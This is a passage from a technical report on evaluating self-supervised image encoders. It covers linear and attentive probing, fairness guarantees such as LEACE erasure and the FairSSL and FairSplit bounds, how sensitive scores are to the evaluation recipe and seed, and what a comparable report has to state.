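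Dubois and colleagues' findings agree with this. The difference between training and test accuracy is the sum of their two generalisation terms. The imaginary encoder's failure would appear entirely in the encoder generalisation term, which they found to be small. Both sets of experiments mainly used test images similar to the training images. When Bansal and colleagues added more altered copies to the head's training data, making it less like the test data, the memorisation gap shrank but the rationality gap grew. A dataset from another hospital or country could differ from the training data much more.

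### Which representations suit unknown tasks

A linear score on ImageNet measures performance on one task, but a general encoder is meant to serve many. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, ask which distribution of representations is best when nobody knows the task in advance. Their answer is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same variance in every direction. Their training method, also called LeJEPA, pushes representations towards this shape. A large vision transformer trained with it reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet under linear evaluation.

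For linear heads, the argument consists of two lemmas about least-squares regression. Both compare two representations with the same features and total variance, but only one representation spreads that variance equally over all directions. By the first lemma, with a penalty on large weights, there is always some task for which the unequal representation gives a more biased head. By the second, without a penalty, the weights of a head trained on the unequal representation vary more from one training set to another.

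The second lemma has less to do with accuracy than it seems. The variance of the weights is proportional to the sum of 1/v over all directions, where v is the variance of the representation in that direction. With two directions, the sum is 2 if both variances are 1, and about 10.5 if they are 1.9 and 0.1. But an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other, so an unpenalised head makes the same predictions from both. The weight on the low-variance direction varies more, but it multiplies a smaller feature.

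The case for equal variances therefore rests on the first lemma, which is about the worst task. Under the earlier formula s²/(s² + λ), with a penalty of λ = 0.1, the equal representation keeps 91% of the effect whichever direction the task depends on. The unequal one keeps 95% if the task depends on the strong direction, but only 50% if it depends on the weak one.

Balestriero and LeCun extend the result to nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, for which the isotropic Gaussian minimises the main part of the squared bias. This result also depends on assumptions about future tasks. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026), which adapts the method to multiple data types, notes that the original analysis treats all directions as equally likely to matter. A different assumption changes which distribution is best.

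Evidence from trained encoders suggests that ImageNet is one of the lucky tasks. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) finds that LeJEPA's representations do not have the intended shape, partly because its test for that shape is weak. With batches of 256 examples, the test accepted sets of 64-dimensional vectors that occupied only 48 dimensions.

Das and Chaudhari also tested a consequence of the theory, which is that a vector's length is independent of its direction in an isotropic Gaussian. They trained vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes with three versions of the training objective and averaged the linear accuracy over three runs. LeJEPA's own version reached 78.92%. A stricter version, which also enforced the independence of length and direction, reached 79.98%. Removing only the independence requirement from the stricter version raised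 accuracy to 81.00%, although length and direction were more dependent than in either of the other versions. Ambiguous images tended to have shorter vectors, and enforcing independence would remove this useful structure.

This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst-case task, because the experiment used a single ordinary task. But it means a higher ImageNet score can come from a representation that suits ImageNet's classes better and is no better for tasks in general. A penalised head for a different task, such as recognising a medical condition, may depend on directions in which the same representation varies very little. The head's accuracy could then be low even if the encoder has kept all the information the task requires.

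## What theory allows one to conclude about fairness from linear classifiers

A group gap measured with one head describes only that head. Calling the encoder fair is a claim about every head anyone might train on it, so it has to rest on a property of the representation that holds whatever the head's weights are. For example, if two groups have the same average representation, which is easy to check, every linear head gives them the same average score. But equal average scores guarantee very little about the decisions people receive.

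### Equal group means

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the average representations of two groups. A linear head gives each person the score wᵀz + b, so the groups' average scores differ by

$$(w^\top\mu_1+b)-(w^\top\mu_0+b)=w^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

If the two groups' mean representations, μ₀ and μ₁, are equal, the groups have the same average score under every linear head w, no matter which labels, penalty or learning rate produced it. If the means differ, some head gives the groups different average scores, for example the one with w = μ₁ − μ₀. The gap in average scores is at most ‖w‖·‖μ₁ − μ₀‖, so it is small when the means are nearly equal and the head's weights are small.

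Whether a linear classifier can learn to predict the group also depends on whether the group means are equal. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) calls a representation linearly guarded if, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor of the group has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean, or equivalently when every feature has zero covariance with group membership. Linear erasure aims for this property, so it amounts to making the group means equal.

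One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss over a group is at least the loss at its average prediction for that group. If the means are equal, the average prediction is the same for all groups, so a constant guess does at least as well. For the other direction, take two groups and let p be the share of people in group 1. The best constant guess is p. With a = 1 for members of group 1 and a = 0 for everyone else, the gradient of the cross-entropy at that guess is

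$$\mathbb{E}[(p-a)z]=p(1-p)(\mu_0-\mu_1)$$

If the means differ, the gradient is not zero, and a small step against it beats the constant guess.

### How LEACE edits a representation

Many edits equalise the group means, including the useless one of replacing every representation with zeros. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant" that changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance. With μ for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix of the features, the formula is

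$$r(z)=z-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu)$$

The edit first centres the representation and whitens it, which makes the features uncorrelated with variance 1. The matrix P then keeps only the part that lies along the differences between the whitened group means. Multiplying by Σ^{1/2} undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original. (If some direction has no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) For two groups, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space. With δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the formula becomes

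$$r(z)=z-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

For example, suppose that two features, z₁ and z₂, have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and that the groups differ only in their average on z₁. LEACE replaces z₁ with its best linear prediction from z₂, which turns (z₁, z₂) into (0.6z₂, z₂) with a mean squared change of 0.64. Setting z₁ to zero, as an ordinary orthogonal projection would, also equalises the means, but the mean squared change is 1. An unpenalised head does equally well on either version, since both contain only the information in z₂.

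LEACE can edit a new person's representation without knowing their group, but it needs estimates of the means and covariance from people whose groups are known. The group means become exactly equal in that sample but only approximately equal elsewhere, and the error is largest when one group is small. LEACE can also remove information the task needs if group and label are correlated. SPLINCE, a variant analysed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, equalises the means while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label.

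### What equal means leave open

*LEACE* lists "statistical parity" of every linear classifier among the conditions equivalent to equal group means. This must refer to average scores, because selection rates can still differ. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with standard deviation 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. If the classifier selects everyone who scores above 1, it selects 15.9% of the first group and 30.9% of the second.

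Lowering the threshold to −1 reverses the gap, with selection rates of 84.1% and 69.1%. At a threshold of 0, both rates are 50%. The threshold only sets the head's offset, so three heads with identical weights on the same representation can select one group more often, the other more often, or both equally.

Skewed scores allow much larger gaps in selection rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while in the other group three-quarters score −1 and one-quarter score 3. Both means are 0, but a threshold of −0.5 selects 100% of the first group and 25% of the second. If the high scores are rarer, and higher to keep the mean at 0, the gap can come arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points.

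In the same example, a linear rule can still identify the group well after linear erasure. If the groups are equally large, guessing "first group" for everyone above −0.5 is right for 87.5% of people. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Similarly, logistic regression learned nothing from the exclusive-or example, although a linear rule with 75% accuracy existed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. In the example with the −0.5 threshold, AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for an uninformative score.

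Equal means can even work against equalised odds, which compares people with the same true label. In the worked example earlier in this report, 40% of Group A and 20% of Group B had a positive true label. Suppose positives average a score of 1 and negatives a score of −1 in both groups. The group averages are then −0.2 and −0.6. Raising every score in Group B by 0.4 makes these averages equal, but positives and negatives in Group B then each average 0.4 higher than those in Group A. In general, if the groups have different shares of positives and a head gives positives and negatives different average scores, the groups' averages cannot match both overall and within each label. Equalised odds therefore calls for equal means among the positives and equal means among the negatives, a condition that depends on the task.

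### A condition that covers decisions

To get a guarantee about selection rates, treat a head's yes-or-no decision as a guess at the person's group. The balanced accuracy of this guess, meaning the average of its accuracies in the two groups, is

$$\frac12+\frac12\,\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)\big|$$

A 15-point gap in selection rates corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 57.5% in identifying the group. So if no linear rule can identify the group with a balanced accuracy above 52%, no linear head for any yes-or-no task can have a demographic parity gap above 4 points.

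Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove a related result about usable information. They consider linear attribute classifiers that output one of two fixed probabilities, such as 10% and 90%, depending only on which side of the boundary the input falls. If such classifiers can extract less than ε of usable information about the group from the representation, they can also extract less than ε from the decisions of any linear yes-or-no head. This holds because applying the head and then guessing the group from its decision is itself a classifier of this kind. The examples above have equal means but do not meet the theorem's condition.

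The condition is hard to verify. Researchers usually test for group information by training a logistic regression probe, which minimises a convex loss and can therefore score at chance even when a linear rule with 87.5% accuracy exists. Searching directly for the most accurate linear rule is much harder in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Exact parity for all linear heads also requires removing all information about group membership from the representations, including information that only non-linear heads could use. If every linear head, with every possible offset, selects the two groups at exactly the same rate, then the groups have the same distribution of scores along every direction. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, they then have the same distribution of representations, so non-linear heads cannot distinguish them either.

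A linear head with more than two classes can leak group membership in another way. Ravfogel and colleagues use the four clusters of the exclusive-or example, with the group in place of the label, so a linear attribute classifier trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But a four-class linear head whose weight vectors point towards the four corners can identify the cluster, and therefore the group. If the classes were four diagnoses, each group would receive only two of them. A yes-or-no head can also reveal group membership here, because it can select a single corner, which contains half of one group and nobody from the other. The theorem for yes-or-no heads therefore needs the stricter family of attribute classifiers.

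### A bound with within-group variability

Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026), in *FairSSL*, bound the gap in decisions with a term for the spread of scores inside each group. Their method trains encoders on medical data that combine two sources, such as audio and video. In the theory, the head answers "yes" at random with probability σ(wᵀz + b), where σ is the sigmoid function. Let v₀ and v₁ be the average distances between a member's score and the group's average score. Since the slope of σ is never above 1/4,

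$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)\big|\le\tfrac14\big|w^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)\big|+\tfrac14(v_0+v_1)$$

The first term is the difference in average scores. The second accounts for the error from treating every member of a group as if they had the group's average score.

For the groups with standard deviations 1 and 2, the first term is zero, v₀ is about 0.8 and v₁ is about 1.6, so the bound allows a gap of up to 60 points. With a threshold of 1 and random decisions, the selection rates are 30.3% and 35.2%, a gap of 4.9 points, so the bound holds here but is loose.

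The bound does not hold for ordinary heads, which select everyone above a threshold. Dividing all the scores and the threshold by 100 does not change who is selected, so the selection gap stays at 15 points, but the bound shrinks to 0.6.

FairSSL's training also pushes the two terms in opposite directions. One part of its loss brings different people's representations closer together, which limits the distance between group means. Another part keeps the representations from collapsing to a point by requiring each feature to have a minimum standard deviation. With 256 features, a minimum standard deviation of 1 within each group and two groups of equal size, the resulting limit on ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ is at least 32, which is loose enough to permit any gap for a head with weights of length 1.

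The measured results are mixed, which is consistent with such a loose guarantee. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates was 1.08 for the baseline and between 0.99 and 1.02 for the four versions of FairSSL. The ratio between age groups was 1.07 for the baseline and further from parity for all four versions, at between 1.11 and 1.43, although the equalised odds ratio improved.

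A ratio of 1 can also mean that a head has stopped distinguishing anyone. On D-Vlog, a set of video diaries used to detect depression, one version reached a selection ratio of 1.00. Its recall was 100%, while its accuracy and precision were both 58%, which is what a classifier scores by answering "yes" for everyone. (Its equal opportunity ratio should then also be 1, but Cheong and colleagues report 2.21, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.)

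### FairSplit and the role of the linear head

FairSplit, a method that Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, introduce, divides the features into a "Fair Space", which the head reads, and a "Sensitive Space", which it does not. Training the encoder with both task labels and group labels pushes group information into the second part. The theorem bounds the largest distance between two groups' average class scores by

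$$c\,B\sqrt{K d_f}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(z_f,A)}$$

where K is the number of classes, d_f is the number of features in the Fair Space z_f, B is the largest absolute weight in the head, and c depends on the groups' sizes. HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence. In the linear form used here, it is the sum of the squared covariances between the features and indicators of group membership.

With two groups, the terms for group size cancel and the bound becomes B√(Kd_f)·‖μ₁ − μ₀‖, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the group means in the Fair Space. The theorem thus extends the first formula in this section to allow small differences in means. It needs a linear head for the same reason, and it likewise covers average scores but not selection rates. On the trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the actual gap in average scores on Adult, a set of income records, and 14.3 times the gap on COMPAS, a set of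 criminal records with one very small group.

Shkabrii and colleagues also tested heads that the theorem does not cover. The heads predicted whether annotators had labelled a celebrity in a CelebA photograph as attractive, with gender as the protected attribute. The table gives averages over five runs, in percentage points except in the last column. The equalised odds gap is the sum of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

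| Training | Head | Average precision | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Features read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Linear | 84.5 | 52.8 | 75.0 | 512 |
| Ordinary | Non-linear | 85.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 | 512 |
| FairSplit | Linear | 80.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 | 334 |
| FairSplit | Non-linear | 81.7 | 23.1 | 11.0 | 369 |

Most of the improvement remains with a non-linear head, but both gaps are larger than with a linear one. This may be because a non-linear head can use group information that a linear head cannot. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the head, however, because each head had its own trained encoder and the two Fair Spaces differ in size. The non-linear results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.0 for the equalised odds gap.

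Attribute probes on these models show that the size of a group gap can be only loosely related to how easily group information can be detected. On features from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, linear probes identified gender from the Fair Space with 50% to 64% balanced accuracy, depending on the task, but non-linear probes reached 89% to 97%. On the CelebA model with the linear head, even a linear probe reached 88.2%, slightly more than the 85.7% for the ordinary model, whose demographic parity gap was almost three times as large. Group information was available to both heads, but they depended on it to very different degrees.

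### Limits for every encoder

Some conflicts between accuracy and fairness come from the task, so no encoder or head can avoid them. A group's selection rate can differ from its share of true positives only if the head makes errors, and the difference is never larger than the group's error rate. Two groups with different shares of positives can therefore have similar selection rates only at the cost of errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), whose result Shkabrii and colleagues apply to their own benchmarks, proved that

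$$\mathrm{error}_0+\mathrm{error}_1\ge|\pi_1-\pi_0|-\text{demographic parity gap}$$

where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of positives. On CelebA these shares differ by 40 points. With a demographic parity gap of 18.3 points, the two error rates must add up to at least 21.7 points, however good the encoder is.

The loss in average precision grows with the difference in shares. Shkabrii and colleagues resampled the CelebA photographs to vary only this difference, using smiling as the task. When the shares differed by 5 points, FairSplit reduced the demographic parity gap from 4.0 to 0.7 and lost 0.9 points of average precision. When they differed by 45 points, it reduced the gap from 45.7 to 20.3 and lost 6.7 points.

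An encoder that hides the group completely incurs the full loss of accuracy that demographic parity requires on every such task, because every head on it has a demographic parity gap of zero. Equalised odds avoids this conflict, since a perfect classifier satisfies it, but it raises another problem for general-purpose encoders. Lechner and colleagues (2021) proved that no representation can guarantee fairness for all tasks.

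Suppose, for example, that an encoder gives each person a code of 0 or 1, and half of each group has each code. In the first task, the positives are exactly the people with code 1, so a head that predicts positive for code 1 makes no errors and satisfies equalised odds. In the second task, the same is true in Group A, but the positives in Group B are half of the people with code 1 and half of those with code 0. The same head now finds all the positives in Group A but only half of those in Group B, and its false-positive rates are 0% and 50% respectively. Only heads that ignore the code satisfy equalised odds on the second task.

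Demographic parity holds for both tasks in this example because the codes are equally common in the two groups. It fails when the code frequencies differ between groups. At a hospital where 70% of Group A and 30% of Group B have code 1, the same head has a demographic parity gap of 40 points. Any guarantee about a representation therefore also depends on the population it encodes.

### Guarantees for known tasks and heads

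Most people probably don't need a guarantee for every task, head and population. A hospital that uses one linear head for one diagnosis can compare group means separately among patients with and without the disease, and check the spread of scores. Cheong and colleagues give their bound in this conditional form. When applied only to people whose true label is positive, it limits the equal opportunity gap for that task. They argue that considering only linear heads isolates what the training objective guarantees about the representation itself. This restriction is reasonable when the encoder's developer also controls the head, but less so when outsiders can train any head they like.

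A restricted guarantee can extend somewhat beyond its original task. The FairSplit bound depends on group means in the Fair Space, which stay the same when the labels change. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this on two CLIP encoders and DINOv2, a self-distillation encoder. They froze each encoder, trained a small network on top to find a Fair Space for predicting high cheekbones, and froze that network too. They then trained a new linear head to predict whether the person was young, without using any gender labels. The demographic parity gap was 9 to 12 points, compared with 21 to 24 for the same procedure without FairSplit, and average precision was 3 to 4 points lower. Both tasks used the same celebrity photographs and protected attribute, so the experiment does not test whether the result extends to a different population.

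## Experiments that vary the evaluation recipe

The theory above concerns the best linear head, or all linear heads at once, but a published score comes from the single head that one training run produced. The settings of that run can affect the score more than the choice of encoder does. In *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023) evaluated a public MoCo v3 encoder on ImageNet and got 73.2% with MoCo v3's own recipe and 47.8% with DINO's.

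### Recipes in current use

Researchers still do not share one recipe, and the table compares four from 2026 papers. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) studies encoders trained by masked reconstruction. Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, propose a change to the contrastive loss. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, introduce the Bootleg training method. They evaluate it with their own recipe and that of I-JEPA, an earlier joint-embedding predictive method for images.

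| Recipe | Optimiser | Passes through the data | Features read | Normalisation before the head | Heads per encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* | SGD | 100 | Average of last-layer patches | None described | One setting |
| Erol and colleagues | Adam | 100 | Output before the projection head | None described | One setting, five seeds |
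| Lowe and colleagues, own recipe | AdamW | 20 | Patch average or class token | Batch or layer normalisation | 25 settings for each kind of feature |
| Lowe and colleagues, I-JEPA's recipe | LARS | 50 | Last layer, or last four layers joined | With and without batch normalisation | 24 settings |

SGD is plain gradient descent on random batches. Adam and AdamW adapt the step size for each weight, and LARS adapts it for each layer. The 24 heads in the last row cover every combination of two feature choices, two normalisation choices, three learning rates and two penalties on large weights.

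Lowe and colleagues report the higher of the patch and class-token scores. With their own recipe, an encoder that has a class token therefore gets 50 attempts, while I-JEPA, which has none, gets 25. Both recipes also choose the best head using the same images that supply the reported score. This inflates ImageNet scores only slightly. If 25 heads were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 0.4 points too high on 50,000 images, and real heads make similar errors, which reduces the inflation further. The inflation can be serious for a small group. With 20 positives and a true-positive rate of 70%, the highest measured rate among 25 such heads would be almost 19 points too high. Erol and colleagues avoid the problem by setting aside 20% of the labelled training images to choose settings.

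### Learning rate and feature normalisation

Lee and colleagues evaluated the released encoders of six self-supervised methods and one supervised network, DeiT, with three recipes each. All the encoders are small vision transformers except MAE's, which is one size larger. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. The last two columns repeat two of the recipes with batch normalisation added before the head. The third recipe, MAE's, already includes it.

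| Encoder | DINO recipe | MoCo v3 recipe | MAE recipe | DINO recipe, normalised | MoCo v3 recipe, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (supervised) | 79.4 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| DINO | 76.9 | 70.5 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.8 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| MUGS | 77.9 | 72.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| iBOT | 77.8 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| MSN | 76.6 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
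| MAE | 32.3 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.4 |

MoCo v3's encoder ranks second among the six self-supervised encoders with its own recipe and fifth with DINO's. The two recipes list learning rates of 3 and 0.001 for this encoder. Training speed also depends on the scale of the features, so a learning rate that suits one encoder can be far too small or too large for another.

Lee and colleagues found that the encoders' features differ greatly in spread, but overall spread does not fully explain the results. MoCo v3 and MAE did worst at a learning rate of 0.001, even though their features are relatively widely spread, which should speed up learning at a low rate. The features that separate the classes may vary little even when others vary a lot.

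Batch normalisation removes most of this sensitivity to the recipe. Switching between the DINO and MoCo v3 recipes moved the self-supervised scores by 3 to 27 points without it, but by at most 1.5 points with it. Lee and colleagues fixed the layer's usually learned scale at 1 and shift at 0, so at test time it only shifts and rescales each feature by stored values. A linear head could do the same through its own weights and offsets, so normalisation makes a good solution easier to find without expanding the set of functions the head can represent. Most of the 25 points that MoCo v3 lost under DINO's recipe were therefore lost because the head was poorly optimised, not because the features lacked the information.

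Lee and colleagues recommend batch normalisation as a standard part of linear evaluation, although a well-tuned head can do slightly better without it. Under MoCo v3's own recipe, for example, adding normalisation lowers the model's score from 73.2% to 72.1%. Even with normalisation, recipes differ enough to matter when two models score closely. iBOT leads MSN by 0.4 points under DINO's recipe and by 0.3 under MoCo v3's, but switching between the recipes changes each model's score by more than a point.

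Nearest-neighbour evaluation was much steadier. Changing k from 5 to 100 moved no encoder's accuracy by more than 1.8 points.

Fine-tuning results varied far more. On photographs of cars, iBOT reached 92.4%, 11.6% or 6.1% depending on the fine-tuning recipe, while the supervised network stayed between 80% and 89%. Lee and colleagues traced much of this variation to weight decay, the penalty on large weights, during self-supervised training. They trained two iBOT encoders that differed only in this setting. Linear evaluation barely distinguished them, with scores of 74.25% and 74.23%, but after a short fine-tuning run on the cars, one reached 21.8% and the other 81.1%.

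### Layers and pooling

The choice of features can change a score as much as the learning rate does. DINO's recipe for small vision transformers concatenates the class tokens of the last four layers. *What to Hide from Your Students* (2022) points out that the corresponding nearest-neighbour test uses only the last layer, so the linear head gets four times as many features. A difference between the two scores therefore reflects the features as well as the classifier.

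Lowe and colleagues evaluated the small DINO encoder's class token and patch average separately. With their own recipe, the class token scored 76.1% and the patch average scored 62.4%. With I-JEPA's recipe, the patch score rose to 73.1% and the gap shrank from 13.7 points to 3.3. The option of reading four layers probably explains much of the rise, although the optimiser and other settings changed too.

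A trained head can also hide flaws in the features. Masked-reconstruction encoders tend to record where a patch is as well as what it shows. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* removes much of this positional information, but linear accuracy on ImageNet hardly changes because training had already reduced the head's reliance on it.

### Attentive probing

Averaging gives every patch the same weight, including those that show only background. Attentive probing learns the weights from the labelled data, while the encoder stays frozen. In its simplest form, the head has one extra vector u, the query, and compares it with each patch vector x₁, …, x_N:

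$$a_i=\frac{\exp(u^\top x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u^\top x_j)},\qquad z=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i x_i$$

A linear classifier then takes z as input. Suppose an object covers 20 of an image's 196 patches. Averaging gives those patches 10% of the total weight. If the query's score for each of them is 3 higher than for the background patches, they get 70%.

Larger versions use several queries, each with its own learned projection of the patches, and join the results. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the video method V-JEPA, used a probe with 12 such attention heads.

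*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares linear and attentive probes across many encoders on ImageNet. Its own attentive probe uses 32 queries by default.

| Encoder | Training | Linear | Attentive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, small | Masked reconstruction | 47.4% | 64.6% | 17.2 |
| MAE, base | Masked reconstruction | 67.7% | 75.6% | 7.9 |
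| MAE, large | Masked reconstruction | 76.0% | 79.3% | 3.3 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | Self-distillation | 74.3% | 75.1% | 0.8 |
| DINO, base | Self-distillation | 77.3% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| DINOv3, large | Self-distillation and masking | 86.6% | 87.1% | 0.5 |
| DiT, extra large | Image generation | 32.7% | 57.0% | 24.3 |

The gains are largest for encoders that were not trained to summarize the whole image. MAE is trained to reconstruct individual patches, so its useful information stays spread across them. DINO's training objective acts on the class token, which already contains the information the linear head uses. With these gains, the base MAE encoder overtakes BYOL but still trails DINO.

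The rankings change more on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal photographs on which Lowe and colleagues trained both kinds of head. The base MAE encoder scored 43.3% with a linear head, well below DINO's 63.7%, but 70.7% with an attentive head, slightly above DINO's 70.1%. CAPI, another masked method, scored 47.6% with the linear head and 80.7% with the attentive one.

Results for the base MAE encoder suggest that such gains come more from pooling than from extra capacity in the head, although the attentive probe of Lowe and colleagues also contains a small non-linear network that could contribute. In *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, a single query of 768 numbers raised the encoder's accuracy from 66.7% with plain averaging to 71.7%. Another version compressed the features and reached 70.3% with about a quarter of the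 linear head's parameters. But attention does not always help. In the tests by Lowe and colleagues, the attentive probe lowered the large iBOT encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 79.2%.

The attentive probe's final layer is linear, but its pooling weights depend on the image, so it may weight different patches in photographs of different groups. Equal group means for the patch average therefore no longer guarantee equal average scores. A fairness claim that relies on this guarantee requires checking the group means again after the learned pooling.

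### Bootleg and I-JEPA's own protocol

A new method can outperform others partly because the evaluation recipe suits it. Lowe and colleagues tested this for Bootleg, which, like I-JEPA, hides parts of an image and trains a network to predict a teacher's representations of them. Bootleg takes its targets from several layers spread through the teacher, while I-JEPA uses only the last layer.

Lowe and colleagues rebuilt I-JEPA's evaluation protocol and first checked it on encoders with published scores. The base MAE encoder scored 68.9% (published score 68.0%), the large MAE encoder 76.9% (76.0%), and the official "huge" I-JEPA encoder 79.1% (79.3%). They then applied the protocol to their own encoders. The table gives Bootleg's lead over I-JEPA in percentage points.

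| Encoder size | Bootleg's recipe | I-JEPA's recipe | I-JEPA's recipe, patch features only | I-JEPA's recipe, against I-JEPA's published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 18.0 | 12.5 | 11.7 | No published score |
| Base | 9.7 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Large | 10.7 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1.7 |

Bootleg leads I-JEPA under both recipes, but the size of the lead depends on the recipe. For the small encoder, the lead is almost a third smaller under I-JEPA's protocol. Restricting Bootleg to patch features, the only kind I-JEPA has, reduces the lead by roughly another point.

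The last column is more doubtful because no official I-JEPA encoders were available in these three sizes, so Lowe and colleagues trained their own. Under the same protocol, these scored 3.4 points (base) and at least 7.3 points (large) below the figures that I-JEPA's developers had published. Since the protocol reproduced the scores of released encoders, the shortfall must come from the training of the new ones, though Lowe and colleagues could not find the reason. Re-running a protocol guards against a biased test but does not correct for a poorly trained baseline. Bootleg still beats the published figures, but for the large encoder its lead is 1.7 points over the published I-JEPA figure, compared with 9.0 over the I-JEPA encoder that Lowe and colleagues trained.

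In the same experiment, changing the recipe also reversed the ranking of the large MAE encoder and data2vec 2.0, another masked method with a teacher. MAE scored higher with Bootleg's recipe (75.5% against 72.7%) and lower with I-JEPA's (76.9% against 77.9%).

### Variation between seeds

Linear evaluation involves two random seeds. One sets the encoder's initial weights and the order of its training data, and the other does the same for the head. Lowe and colleagues trained three small encoders with each of three methods, changing only the encoder's seed within each method. The standard deviation of linear accuracy on the patch average was 0.2 points for MAE (mean 43.2%), 0.6 for Bootleg (67.2%) and 2.9 for I-JEPA (51.5%). A single I-JEPA run could easily score three points above or below the average, which is more than the difference between many published methods.

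Training more heads does not reduce this uncertainty. With E encoders and H heads on each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{E}+\frac{\sigma_h^2}{EH}}$$

where σ_e is the standard deviation between encoders and σ_h that between heads on one encoder. Suppose σ_e is 2.9, as for I-JEPA, and σ_h is 0.2. Four encoders with five heads each then give a standard error of 1.45 points, and a thousand heads each would give practically the same. The 95% interval is about 4.6 points either way. Treating the 20 scores as independent would typically shrink it to about 1.2 points, which is far too narrow.

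Erol and colleagues use this design of four encoders and five heads. They average the five heads' scores for each encoder and compute the interval from the four averages. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their new loss raised a ResNet-50's score from 51.2% (± 0.4) to 56.0% (± 1.2), a clear gain. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the scores were 81.6% (± 0.4) and 81.9% (± 0.3), a difference that could be due to chance.

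Other papers, including one by Wang and colleagues, report an average over five runs. This average is hard to interpret unless the paper also specifies whether each run used a different encoder. Training five heads on one encoder measures how repeatable the evaluation is, but measuring how repeatable the training method is requires a new encoder for each run.

### What a comparable report must state

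Readers can compare two scores only if they know which layers the head took as input, how it pooled them and whether it normalised them. They also need to know which optimiser, learning rates, penalties and numbers of epochs the search covered, and which images were used to choose the final setting. If the best learning rate lies at the edge of the range searched, the range was probably too narrow for that encoder.

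Search budgets should be equal for the encoders as well as the heads. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) compares methods for biomedical images using the same architecture, augmentations, optimiser and number of epochs for every encoder, and the same data splits for every evaluation. Equal budgets are harder to arrange when a new method has extra settings. The loss of Erol and colleagues has several that could be tuned on validation data, while their baseline ran at its default temperature. Equal numbers of attempts can also be unfair if the search range suits only one encoder. For example, a search around 0.001 would have been unfair to MoCo v3 without normalisation.

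Finally, a report should give the number of encoder seeds and head seeds separately, and base any interval for a training method on the variation across encoders. A fairness comparison should report all of this for the group gap as well as for accuracy. In the exclusive-or example, two heads on one encoder had the same accuracy but opposite group gaps, so a search that selects on accuracy alone could return either.

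## Comparisons across many models: does linear accuracy predict other uses?

A linear score on ImageNet is useful mainly as a forecast of how well an encoder will do in other uses. Researchers check the forecast by scoring many encoders on both ImageNet and another use, then comparing the two rankings. Rank correlation measures how closely the rankings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, while Kendall's is the share of pairs of encoders ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

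### The early case against linear evaluation

In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) compared 18 ways of training a network about the size of a ResNet-50. The 19 tasks, each with 1,000 labelled images, included naming flowers, grading eye disease and counting objects in computer-generated scenes. They fine-tuned every network on every task and also trained linear heads on the frozen networks.

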